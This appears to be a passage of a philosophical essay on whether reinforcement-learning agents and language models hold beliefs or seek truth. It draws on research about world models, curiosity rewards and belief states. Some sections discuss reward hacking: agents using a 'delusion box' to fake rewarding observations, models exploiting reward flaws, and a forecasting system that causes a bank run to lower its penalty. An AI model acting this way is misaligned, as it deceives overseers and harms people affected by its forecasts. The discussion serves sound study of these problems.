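### Accurate models that fail and inaccurate ones that succeed

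A model can also be accurate by the usual measure and still lead to bad decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) compared 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task, all trained only to give high probability to the states that came next. Agents using models that were more accurate on data covering the whole range of positions and movements did not clearly earn more reward.

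They then adjusted only the last layer of a good model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the agent do worse without making the predictions less accurate. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's average accuracy slightly improved. The resulting plans looked much the same, except at one moment. Accuracy averaged over thousands of predictions can stay high even when the model makes an error that affects a decision, so the result does not show that accuracy is useless to the agent.

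*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers have often found the same lack of correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of an agent's actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that this mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when its environment changes. The false model in the ferry example was likewise harmless until something changed.

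In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) found a case in which the most useful models were not the most accurate. They simulated bacteria looking for the source of a chemical. A bacterium could sense only whether it was facing towards higher or lower concentrations. It could run straight ahead or tumble, which turned it in a random direction. Each bacterium learned a model of how running and tumbling affected what it sensed.

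While they were learning, some bacteria acted only to reach the chemical, some only to gain information, some at random, and some both to reach the chemical and to gain information. Those that acted only for information or at random learned the most accurate models, but the group with both goals learned to find the source soonest. That group had learned much more about running towards the chemical than about situations that a successful bacterium rarely meets.

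The bacteria that acted only to reach the chemical had the least accurate models overall, although they were the best at predicting the results of their own actions. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of them still had models that were useless for finding the source. One such model, which Tschantz and colleagues examined, predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to leave the bacterium facing the right way, even when it was already facing that way. So the bacterium never ran, and never got the evidence that would have corrected the prediction.

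Tschantz and colleagues also deliberately gave every bacterium a misrepresentation. Its model overestimates how likely it is to face towards higher concentrations, and the bacterium acts to make this come true. They call this a false "belief", in a technical sense of the word. In philosophers' terms, it has the direction of fit of a desire, because the bacterium changes its position to match it. Being false at the start is no more a defect in it than an empty fridge is a defect in a cook's wish for a full one.

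### Whether a false state with the right value is defective

By the reasoning Hofweber and colleagues apply to language models, the state that stands for an island with 5 coins is not defective. The training was meant to produce correct rewards, correct values and good moves, and this state gives the right value. While the agent keeps its policy, no reward it receives will count against the state, and an accurate representation of the two islands would score no better. So the state is not a belief that the ferry leads to an island with 5 coins.

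But the state may not represent an island at all. The coins came from the story told about the example, and MuZero's designers attach no such meaning to its hidden states. The state might represent only that what follows the ferry is worth 5 points on average, which is true. If it predicted 7 instead, rewards would on average fall short, and training would lower the prediction. Such a state varies with a fact about the world and survives training because it gets that fact right, so it meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for representing something. On this reading, its standard of correctness is accuracy about reward, which it meets.

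This reading also makes sense of the errors that He's group found. When a model assigns the wrong value to an unfamiliar series of actions, its state misrepresents what those actions would lead to, much as the frog's signal misrepresents a pellet. Trying the actions could correct the error. The simulated bacteria provide some evidence of this. When Tschantz's group took one of the models that had got stuck and let the bacterium act partly to gain information, it eventually tried running, which corrected the model's false prediction.

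This seems a good reply to the claim that truth is no standard for MuZero's states, but it supports attributing only a very limited kind of belief to MuZero. On Papineau's account, beliefs carry information that can serve many desires. A person who believes that the ferry goes to one of two islands can use that to look for coins, avoid crowds or give directions. Knowing only that the ferry is worth 5 points doesn't help with avoiding crowds or giving directions, and it stops helping with coins once the scoring changes. The policy estimates are further from belief, because their target is what the search chose rather than anything in the game.

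The more varied an agent's goals and policies are, the more its model's states should therefore represent beyond value. This is consistent with both the theorem that more policies and functions leave fewer acceptable models and the result that simulated animals perceived more accurately when they had many different payoffs.

Researchers could check a particular model by adding a second ferry to the game, one that always lands on an island with 5 real coins. Both ferries are worth 5 points, so the model could use the same hidden state for both. The researchers would then keep the hidden states fixed and train a small new network on them to predict a different reward, given for having at least 8 coins. Under that rule, the first ferry is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0. If the model used the same hidden state for both ferries, no new network could predict both values correctly. If the new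 network did predict both, the hidden states would carry information about the islands that predicting the original reward did not require.

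## An agent that must remember what it cannot see

A Go player can look at the board and see nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, but agents in most environments see less. A card player cannot see the other hands, and a robot cannot see around a corner. These environments are partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations depend on the true state but do not fully reveal it. Two situations that look the same may call for different actions, so the agent needs some memory of what came before.

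If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, the ideal memory would be a Bayesian belief state. This is a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The name is a technical term, and a spreadsheet could hold such a list without believing anything. After the agent takes action a and observes o, the probability of each state s′ becomes

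b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N.

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′. The sum runs over all the old states, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

A standard example puts an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. When it listens, it hears a growl on the left or the right, and the growl is on the tiger's side 85% of the time. At first the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. If the agent hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is there becomes

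(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so T leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. A growl on the right instead would return it to 0.5.

Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100. If the tiger is on the left with probability b, opening the right-hand door earns 10b − 100(1 − b) points on average. That is −6.5 when b is 0.85 and about 6.7 when b is 0.97, so opening the door is worthwhile after two growls heard on the left but not after one.

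An agent that has heard left, right and left again has the same belief state as one that has heard left once. The order of the growls doesn't affect what the agent should do next, so it can forget it and keep only the probability. But this assumes the agent can apply the formula. Most agents have to learn by trial and error, without knowing T or O, and only experiments can show whether they end up with anything like a belief state.

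### A memory trained on value

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from step to step as memory. They trained the networks only to estimate the value of each action, and never gave them a belief state or a description of how their environment worked.

One environment was a T-shaped maze. A signal at the start showed whether the treasure lay up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent had to remember this until it reached the junction, 50 or 100 steps away. In a harder version, each step had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. In another environment, the agent had to reach a mountain top using only noisy readings of its altitude. In the harder version, the agent also didn't know which way it was facing.

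The researchers calculated the ideal belief state at each step, or approximated it where there were too many possible states. They then measured how much the network's memory revealed about it, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))].

Shared information is measured in bits. After one growl in the tiger problem, the belief state favours the left or the right, each half the time. A memory that always recorded the side of the growl correctly would share 1 bit with the belief state. A memory that got the side wrong 10% of the time would share 0.53 bits, and one that recorded a random side would share none. A memory that always recorded the opposite side would also share 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the belief state from it. Nobody can calculate the shared information directly when memories are made of many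 numbers, so Lambrechts and his co-authors trained another network to tell real pairs of memory and belief state from mismatched ones, which estimates a lower bound on the information the two share.

Mutual information and reward both rose during training, and networks with more of the first tended to earn more of the second.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
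| Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, 50 steps, some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-step maze, the agent could be in any of 102 states, so the belief state contained at most about 6.67 bits (log₂ 102). The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Most of those bits concern the agent's position. The 102 states are 51 positions multiplied by two possible locations for the treasure, so a network that encoded the agent's exact position but had lost the signal would still have about 5.67 bits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network retained the treasure's location. Earning the maximum reward does show this, because a network without that memory could do no better than chance at the crossroads.

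The most useful experiment for the truth criterion added numbers that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each number at every step, and an ideal belief state would track them all. As training went on, the networks' memories shared more information with the part of the belief state that mattered to reward and less with the part about the drifting numbers. This continued long after the networks had learned to act as well as possible. But some of the irrelevant information remained. With four drifting numbers, the memory still shared more bits with them than with the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

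### A memory trained on the next token

Predicting text or other sequences can also require keeping track of something hidden. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw "01", and has a 75% chance of being 1 for the observer who saw "10".

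Telling the two cases apart does not immediately help a network trained to predict only the next digit. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also look back at the earlier digits when it needs them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers make such distinctions anyway. One of their machines printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next digit.

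Distances between patterns of the transformer's internal activity closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31). This is evidence that the transformer represented more than its next prediction, because otherwise belief states with the same prediction should have looked alike in its activity. The distinctions between these states were spread over several layers, and some were missing from the last layer, which only has to produce the next prediction.

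*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later reported the same geometry in recurrent networks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for it in six ready-made language models. They showed the models 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden machines, most of them newly invented. Linear probes recovered the belief states well, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief state at the last ten letters with another, the model's next prediction mostly changed to match the new state. It's still unclear whether the information in the belief state beyond what is needed to predict the next letter affects any later prediction.

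In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simple agents that respond to each other. The transformers kept a separate belief state for each agent. In the main example, changing one of these states produced nearly the prediction that the change implied, but this did not work for some other pairs of agents.

These transformers would probably have kept the drifting numbers. If someone wrote out the maze agent's observations as text, predicting that text would require predicting the noisy readings, and so tracking the numbers behind them. A text predictor would therefore need both the treasure's location and the drifting numbers, while the value network needed only the location. Each objective selects for remembering whatever it depends on, not for knowing the truth in general.

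### What a capable agent must contain

An agent with many goals may need to know far more than one that looks for treasure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, however its makers built or trained it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

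- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules do not change.
- The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions and never chooses at random.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

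Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who observes the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate, P̂, whose error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must bet on whether the gate will open at most k times or more than k times. If a good agent bets on "more" when k is 60 and on "at most" when k is 80, the lever probably works about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model.

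If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, goals of 101 steps limit the error to about 0.075, and goals of 10,001 steps limit it to about 0.0075. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit at 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not contain any model.

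"Contain" has a weak meaning here. The theorem would also apply to a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history, even though no entry stands for the lever and no evidence could correct the table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not settle what an agent knows or whether it uses the model, for example to plan.

Critics have also questioned whether real agents meet the conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents do well on some tasks and fail on others, so it's unrealistic to expect their models to be accurate everywhere. One badly learned transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee, even if that transition rarely matters. Richens and colleagues' experiments weaken this objection. In a random world of 20 states, their agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, yet the models recovered from them had low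 average errors. Those errors shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the result that requires only good average performance on a set of test goals and allows random choices.

The assumption that the agent sees everything is harder to remove. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but its goals concern the true state, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell. In the proof, the best strategy is to place the right bet at the start and then move at random. If the goals instead concern what the agent observes, the theorem can fail, because an agent whose observations never change could perform perfectly on all such goals while knowing nothing about the world behind them.

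*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a result closer to the tiger problem. If two hidden conditions call for different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a memory that differs between them. The paper tests this with a corridor that ends in a fork, where the controls for up and down were sometimes swapped without any sign. An agent with no memory reached its goal 19% of the time, while agents with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. When an agent first arrived at the fork, a probe could not detect from its memory whether the controls were swapped. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory.

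The theorem places no requirement on the memory when both conditions call for the same action. A second theorem covers agents whose memory is also good enough to estimate value for a rich set of extra goals. It shows that one can work out from such a memory approximately what each action would do next.

### Truth as a means to reward

The value network's memory is accurate only where reward depends on it. This does not by itself show that the memory aims at reward and merely uses truth, because its shortcomings are mostly missing information rather than errors. A person's beliefs aren't defective for leaving out the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. The truth criterion applies to the states a system has and doesn't require a state for every fact.

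The memory of the treasure's location does well on that test. A network that remembered "up" after a signal for "down" would turn the wrong way, so the memory survived training because it was accurate. Reward explains why accuracy mattered, much as survival explains why it matters that a heart pumps. It seems reasonable to say that the memory's function is to represent the treasure's location accurately, even though training aimed at reward.

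Learning to estimate value can even make an agent's degree of confidence matter. After hearing two growls on the left, an agent trained only to choose a door would open the same one whether its memory treated the tiger's location as 97% likely or as certain. But an agent trained to estimate value would predict 10 points if it were certain of the location. The average is 6.7, so training would correct the error. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating value generally requires a richer memory than acting well does.

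The maze is weaker evidence that the memory is a belief, because the signal appears once and nothing later contradicts it. An agent on the mountain that doesn't know which way it is facing must infer this from how its altitude changes as it moves, and a wrong first guess will soon conflict with the readings. Its memory is a better candidate for belief because evidence must be able to change it. Mutual information can't show that the network revises its memory like this. Researchers could check by giving the network, halfway up, the memory of one that was facing the other way. If it does revise its memory, it should set off in the wrong direction and then correct itself as new readings arrive.

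A wider range of goals mainly changes what an agent's states are about. Suppose the dangerous door sometimes hides a bear, which growls differently from the tiger but carries the same 100-point penalty. An agent trained on value doesn't need to remember which animal it heard. If its memory is the same in both cases, the memory is better described as a correct representation of danger than as a false representation of a tiger, much as the ferry's state in MuZero's case might represent only an average reward. If the agent can also earn points by throwing meat to tigers and fish to bears, confusing them loses points, so training will favour a memory that distinguishes them. The truth standard then applies to more of the world, as it did for simulated animals with many different payoffs.

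Even very many goals might not be enough, because it also matters what the goals are about. An agent with a thousand goals, all about its camera's images, could still fail to distinguish the diamond in the vault from a picture of it.

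## An agent rewarded for finding things out

An agent facing the tiger's two doors listens for growls only because listening helps it get the treasure. Once the delay from listening again outweighs the expected gain in treasure, the agent should open a door, even if it is still unsure where the tiger is. An agent rewarded for knowing where the tiger is would have a reason to keep listening. That agent would be truth-seeking because it would act to make its representations more accurate, whereas most of the agents described so far became accurate as a by-product of pursuing something else.

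### An open question

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, compares a detective collecting items at a crime scene with a trash collector who picks up the same items. Only the detective is inquiring, because she collects them to work out who committed the crime. On Friedman's account, an inquirer has a question open, aims to settle it, and is at least somewhat sensitive to information that bears on it.

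Friedman also argues that people who know the answer to a question ought not to be inquiring into it. They sometimes do, as when someone puts their keys in a tennis bag and later spends 20 minutes wondering where they are, but they are then treating a closed question as open. Critics reply that people can sensibly check what they already believe, and Friedman allows that double-checking may be appropriate in some respects. On either view, what an inquirer does should depend on which questions are still open. A robot that photographs every room, whatever it has already seen, gathers information without inquiring, as a trash collector may gather evidence.

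*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could tell the two apart. Researchers give an agent a choice of several actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. If the preference disappears when they switch off the agent's reward for learning, the agent was choosing that action in order to learn.

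An agent can come to know things without seeking them. In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) argues that reinforcement-learning agents gain knowledge, because a fully trained agent's estimates of value are stable only because they are true. AlphaZero is rewarded only for winning, but in chess the whole board is visible. Curiosity helps more when much is hidden and rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. Nagel notes that agents with an added reward for curiosity do well at the game.

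### Information and surprise

A reward for learning needs a measure of how much an agent has learned. Suppose someone playing Twenty Questions knows that the answer is one of 16 equally likely animals. Entropy measures the player's uncertainty. For N equally likely possibilities it is log₂ N bits, so here it is 4 bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) defines the information gain of a question as the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it.

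If eight of the 16 animals are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" leaves eight possibilities whatever the answer. Entropy falls from 4 bits to 3, so the question yields 1 bit. "Is it a penguin?" yields all 4 bits if the answer is yes, but the chance of that is only 1 in 16. Otherwise 15 animals remain and the gain is 0.09 bits, so the average is about 0.34 bits. No yes-or-no question can yield more than 1 bit on average, so 20 perfect questions can pick out one thing from at most 2²⁰, or about a million.

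Some early curious agents were rewarded more simply, for encountering things they had failed to predict. The surprise of an observation with probability p is −log₂ p bits. Suppose such an agent finds a screen on which each of 1,000 pixels turns black or white at random. Every frame carries 1,000 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches, so it stays in front of the screen and learns nothing. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

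Information gain avoids the problem because it leaves out the surprise that no knowledge could remove:

expected information gain = expected surprise − expected surprise for someone who already knew the answer.

For the first growl in the tiger problem, the information gain is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits. The 0.61 bits are subtracted because even someone who knew where the tiger was could not be sure which side the growl would seem to come from. If the question is how the screen works, and the agent already knows that the pixels are random, the gain from another frame is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 bits.

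A related remedy is to reward the agent for learning progress, the rate at which its prediction errors shrink. Its errors on the random screen never shrink, so it gets no reward for watching. But progress can be hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues report that in WorldLLM, a system that revises hypotheses written in ordinary language, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress.

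People also act to reduce uncertainty when the answer is of no use to them. Nagel describes an experiment in which people waited in a room with some trick pens. Pens with red stickers always gave a mild electric shock, pens with green stickers never did, and only some of the pens with yellow stickers did. People clicked the yellow pens, the only ones whose effect they did not already know, more than the red and green ones together.

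Neither kind of reward guarantees truth if the agent measures its own uncertainty. An agent that became certain of "penguin" without asking anything would reduce its entropy by 4 bits. An ideal Bayesian reasoner could not do this, because the evidence fixes its probabilities, but a trained network might. One solution is to measure the probability that the agent assigns to the true answer.

### Whether language models gather evidence and use it

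*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, a workshop paper from 2025, applied this measure to language models playing Twenty Questions. After each turn, the researchers recorded the log-probability the model gave to the true answer. If that probability rose from 0.01 to 0.04, for example, the model had moved 2 bits closer to the truth. Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. Further training taught models to make coherent updates they could not make before. The measure also helped detect models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

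Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, turned the same kind of measure into a reward. If b is the probability that the model gives to the secret word, each turn earns an amount proportional to

max(ln b after the turn − ln b before it, 0).

The model also gets a reward for guessing the word and a penalty for repeating itself or taking too long. The table shows how often two small Qwen3 models found the word within 20 questions.

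| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Rewarded for the final result | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Also rewarded for moving towards the truth | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 670 billion parameters, succeeded 14.4% of the time. Auzina and colleagues also reported more encouraging results about updating. When their small models read games that DeepSeek had played, the probability they gave to the secret word rose on average, and rose faster in the games DeepSeek won.

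Their formula ignores falls in probability, which creates a loophole. If falls counted, the rewards for a whole game would add up to the difference between the final and initial values of ln b, and the model could earn more only by ending up closer to the truth. Because they don't count, a model whose probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2 is rewarded for the recovery, even though it has learned nothing overall. Auzina and colleagues found that training was most stable when falls didn't count, and the penalty for long games makes such swings less rewarding.

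Somebody also has to know the answer during training, so an agent facing questions that nobody has answered must rely on habits it learned elsewhere. The evidence that these habits transfer is mixed. Auzina and colleagues' models improved at unfamiliar tasks such as customer service. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found that training models to imitate a Bayesian agent produced no such transfer to a task left out of training. It also notes that language models tend to lose track of what they have learned.

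Larger models are better at using evidence than at collecting it. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six frontier models on sets of 4 to 1,024 paragraphs. One copy of a model asked yes-or-no questions to identify a secret paragraph, and another copy, which saw only that paragraph, answered them. With 1,024 paragraphs, the first copy had exactly ten questions, so every answer had to yield a full bit. Five models won 45 to 56 of their 68 games, while Claude Opus 5 won 28, mostly because the answering copy made mistakes. The models almost never chose a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. But only two averaged a full bit per question, and one model's opening questions got a yes only 22% of the time, which works out to 0.76 bits per question on average.

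Potash fixed the number of questions, so the models did not have to decide when they knew enough. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to ask for missing facts one at a time. The models recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often answered too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They solved these problems when given the missing facts, so poor reasoning was not the obstacle.

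Some agents answer while their own stated beliefs still leave the question open. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) had vision-language models write down which answers were still possible at each step of a search. It then trained them with rewards based on the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, including a reward for choosing well between answering and looking further. The share of episodes in which the models answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on one benchmark, from 0.4% to 12% on another, and from 36% to 74% on a third. The models had mainly learned not to answer while they still listed several possibilities. Their written beliefs did not become consistently more exact, and each step still gathered about as much evidence as before.

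Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. They accept that a model's predictions can improve as it reads more, but argue that the model chooses its actions to complete a task and loses what it has learned when the text leaves its context window. Inquiry doesn't seem to require lasting memory, since a detective who forgot each case as soon as it closed would still have investigated it. Choosing actions in order to learn matters more, and the evidence supports them on that point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes in agents' beliefs about a simple grid world did not consistently explain changes in the actions they preferred.

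### An agent that controls what it sees

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can earn that reward by learning about the world, but also by making its observations easier to predict. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's senses. The box runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau consider what four idealised agents would do with the box.

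- *An agent that seeks reward* sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it does this, at the latest, once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- *An agent that seeks a goal* makes the box show that it has reached the goal.
- *An agent that seeks correct predictions* makes the box show something predictable, and is then always right.
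- *An agent that seeks knowledge* earns reward by ruling out possible worlds. It has no lasting use for the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone because the agent would be choosing what it sees. If it programs the box to show a blue square, it will see a blue square in every possible world that contains such a box. Unlike looking at the real world, seeing that square cannot rule out any of those worlds.

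The prediction-seeking agent holds no false beliefs about what it will see, but it has stopped finding out about anything else. It is drawn to the box much as an agent rewarded for surprise is drawn to the random screen.

| What earns reward | Random screen | Box showing a constant picture |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | High reward for every frame | None |
| Correct predictions | About half the pixels | Everything |
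| Information gain | None, once the agent knows the pixels are random | None |

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would resist the box but probably not the screen. Ring and Orseau assume that the world runs on a deterministic program, so the agent cannot conclude that the pixels are random. Each new pixel would seem to rule out more programs, so the screen would look endlessly informative. To resist both, the agent also has to consider worlds in which some things happen by chance.

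*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours a different solution, which is to calculate an agent's reward from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. An agent guarding a diamond would gain nothing by faking the camera's picture, because its model would still represent the diamond as missing. The agent would badly need an accurate model, though it would not be seeking truth for its own sake. If it modelled a pistol as a hair dryer, for example, it might shoot itself. Designers would have to identify the part of the model that represents the diamond itself, not just its picture.

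### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecast is self-fulfilling if the probability it gives exactly matches the event's probability once people have reacted to the forecast.

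Suppose there are two such forecasts. If the newspaper prints 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.5, and if it prints 0.95, panic raises the chance to 0.95. The system's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and what happens, counted as 1 for a run and 0 for no run. For a correct forecast of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. Both forecasts are honest, but the system gets a lower penalty by printing 0.95 and helping to cause the run. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.05 would have the same low penalty, so the system gains from making the outcome more certain, whether or not there is a run.

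This reverses belief's direction of fit, because the system picks the forecast that scores best and the world then changes to match it, as the world is supposed to change to match a desire. Checking whether the forecast is true won't expose the problem, because the chance of a run really is 95%. People have self-fulfilling beliefs too, such as a nervous speaker's belief that the speech will go badly, but the speaker doesn't choose that belief for being easy to get right.

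The best-scoring forecast can also be false. Suppose a forecast of q makes the chance of a run 0.3 + 0.5q. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the system forecasts a run with certainty, the chance becomes 0.8 and the expected squared error falls to 0.2. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome, but here it rewards exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations.

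They show that special scoring rules can keep the best forecast as close to self-fulfilling as desired when there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this. Even with two, the rules have to penalise errors vastly more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over the rest. In a model that includes audits, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simpler rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

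Another remedy is for the system to treat the current chance of a run as fixed, move its forecast to match, and repeat this as the chance changes. The process stops only when the forecast is correct, and the system never compares the scores of different self-fulfilling forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The system will move towards 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and towards 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. Its forecasts become honest, but its starting forecast can still determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

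Developers could instead ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the incentive to influence readers, but the answer may become wrong once people read it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explores forecasts that depend on stated conditions. For example, the system could give the chance that the bank fails at each level of withdrawals. If publishing these figures affects the bank only by changing how much money customers withdraw, publishing them cannot make any of them more accurate.
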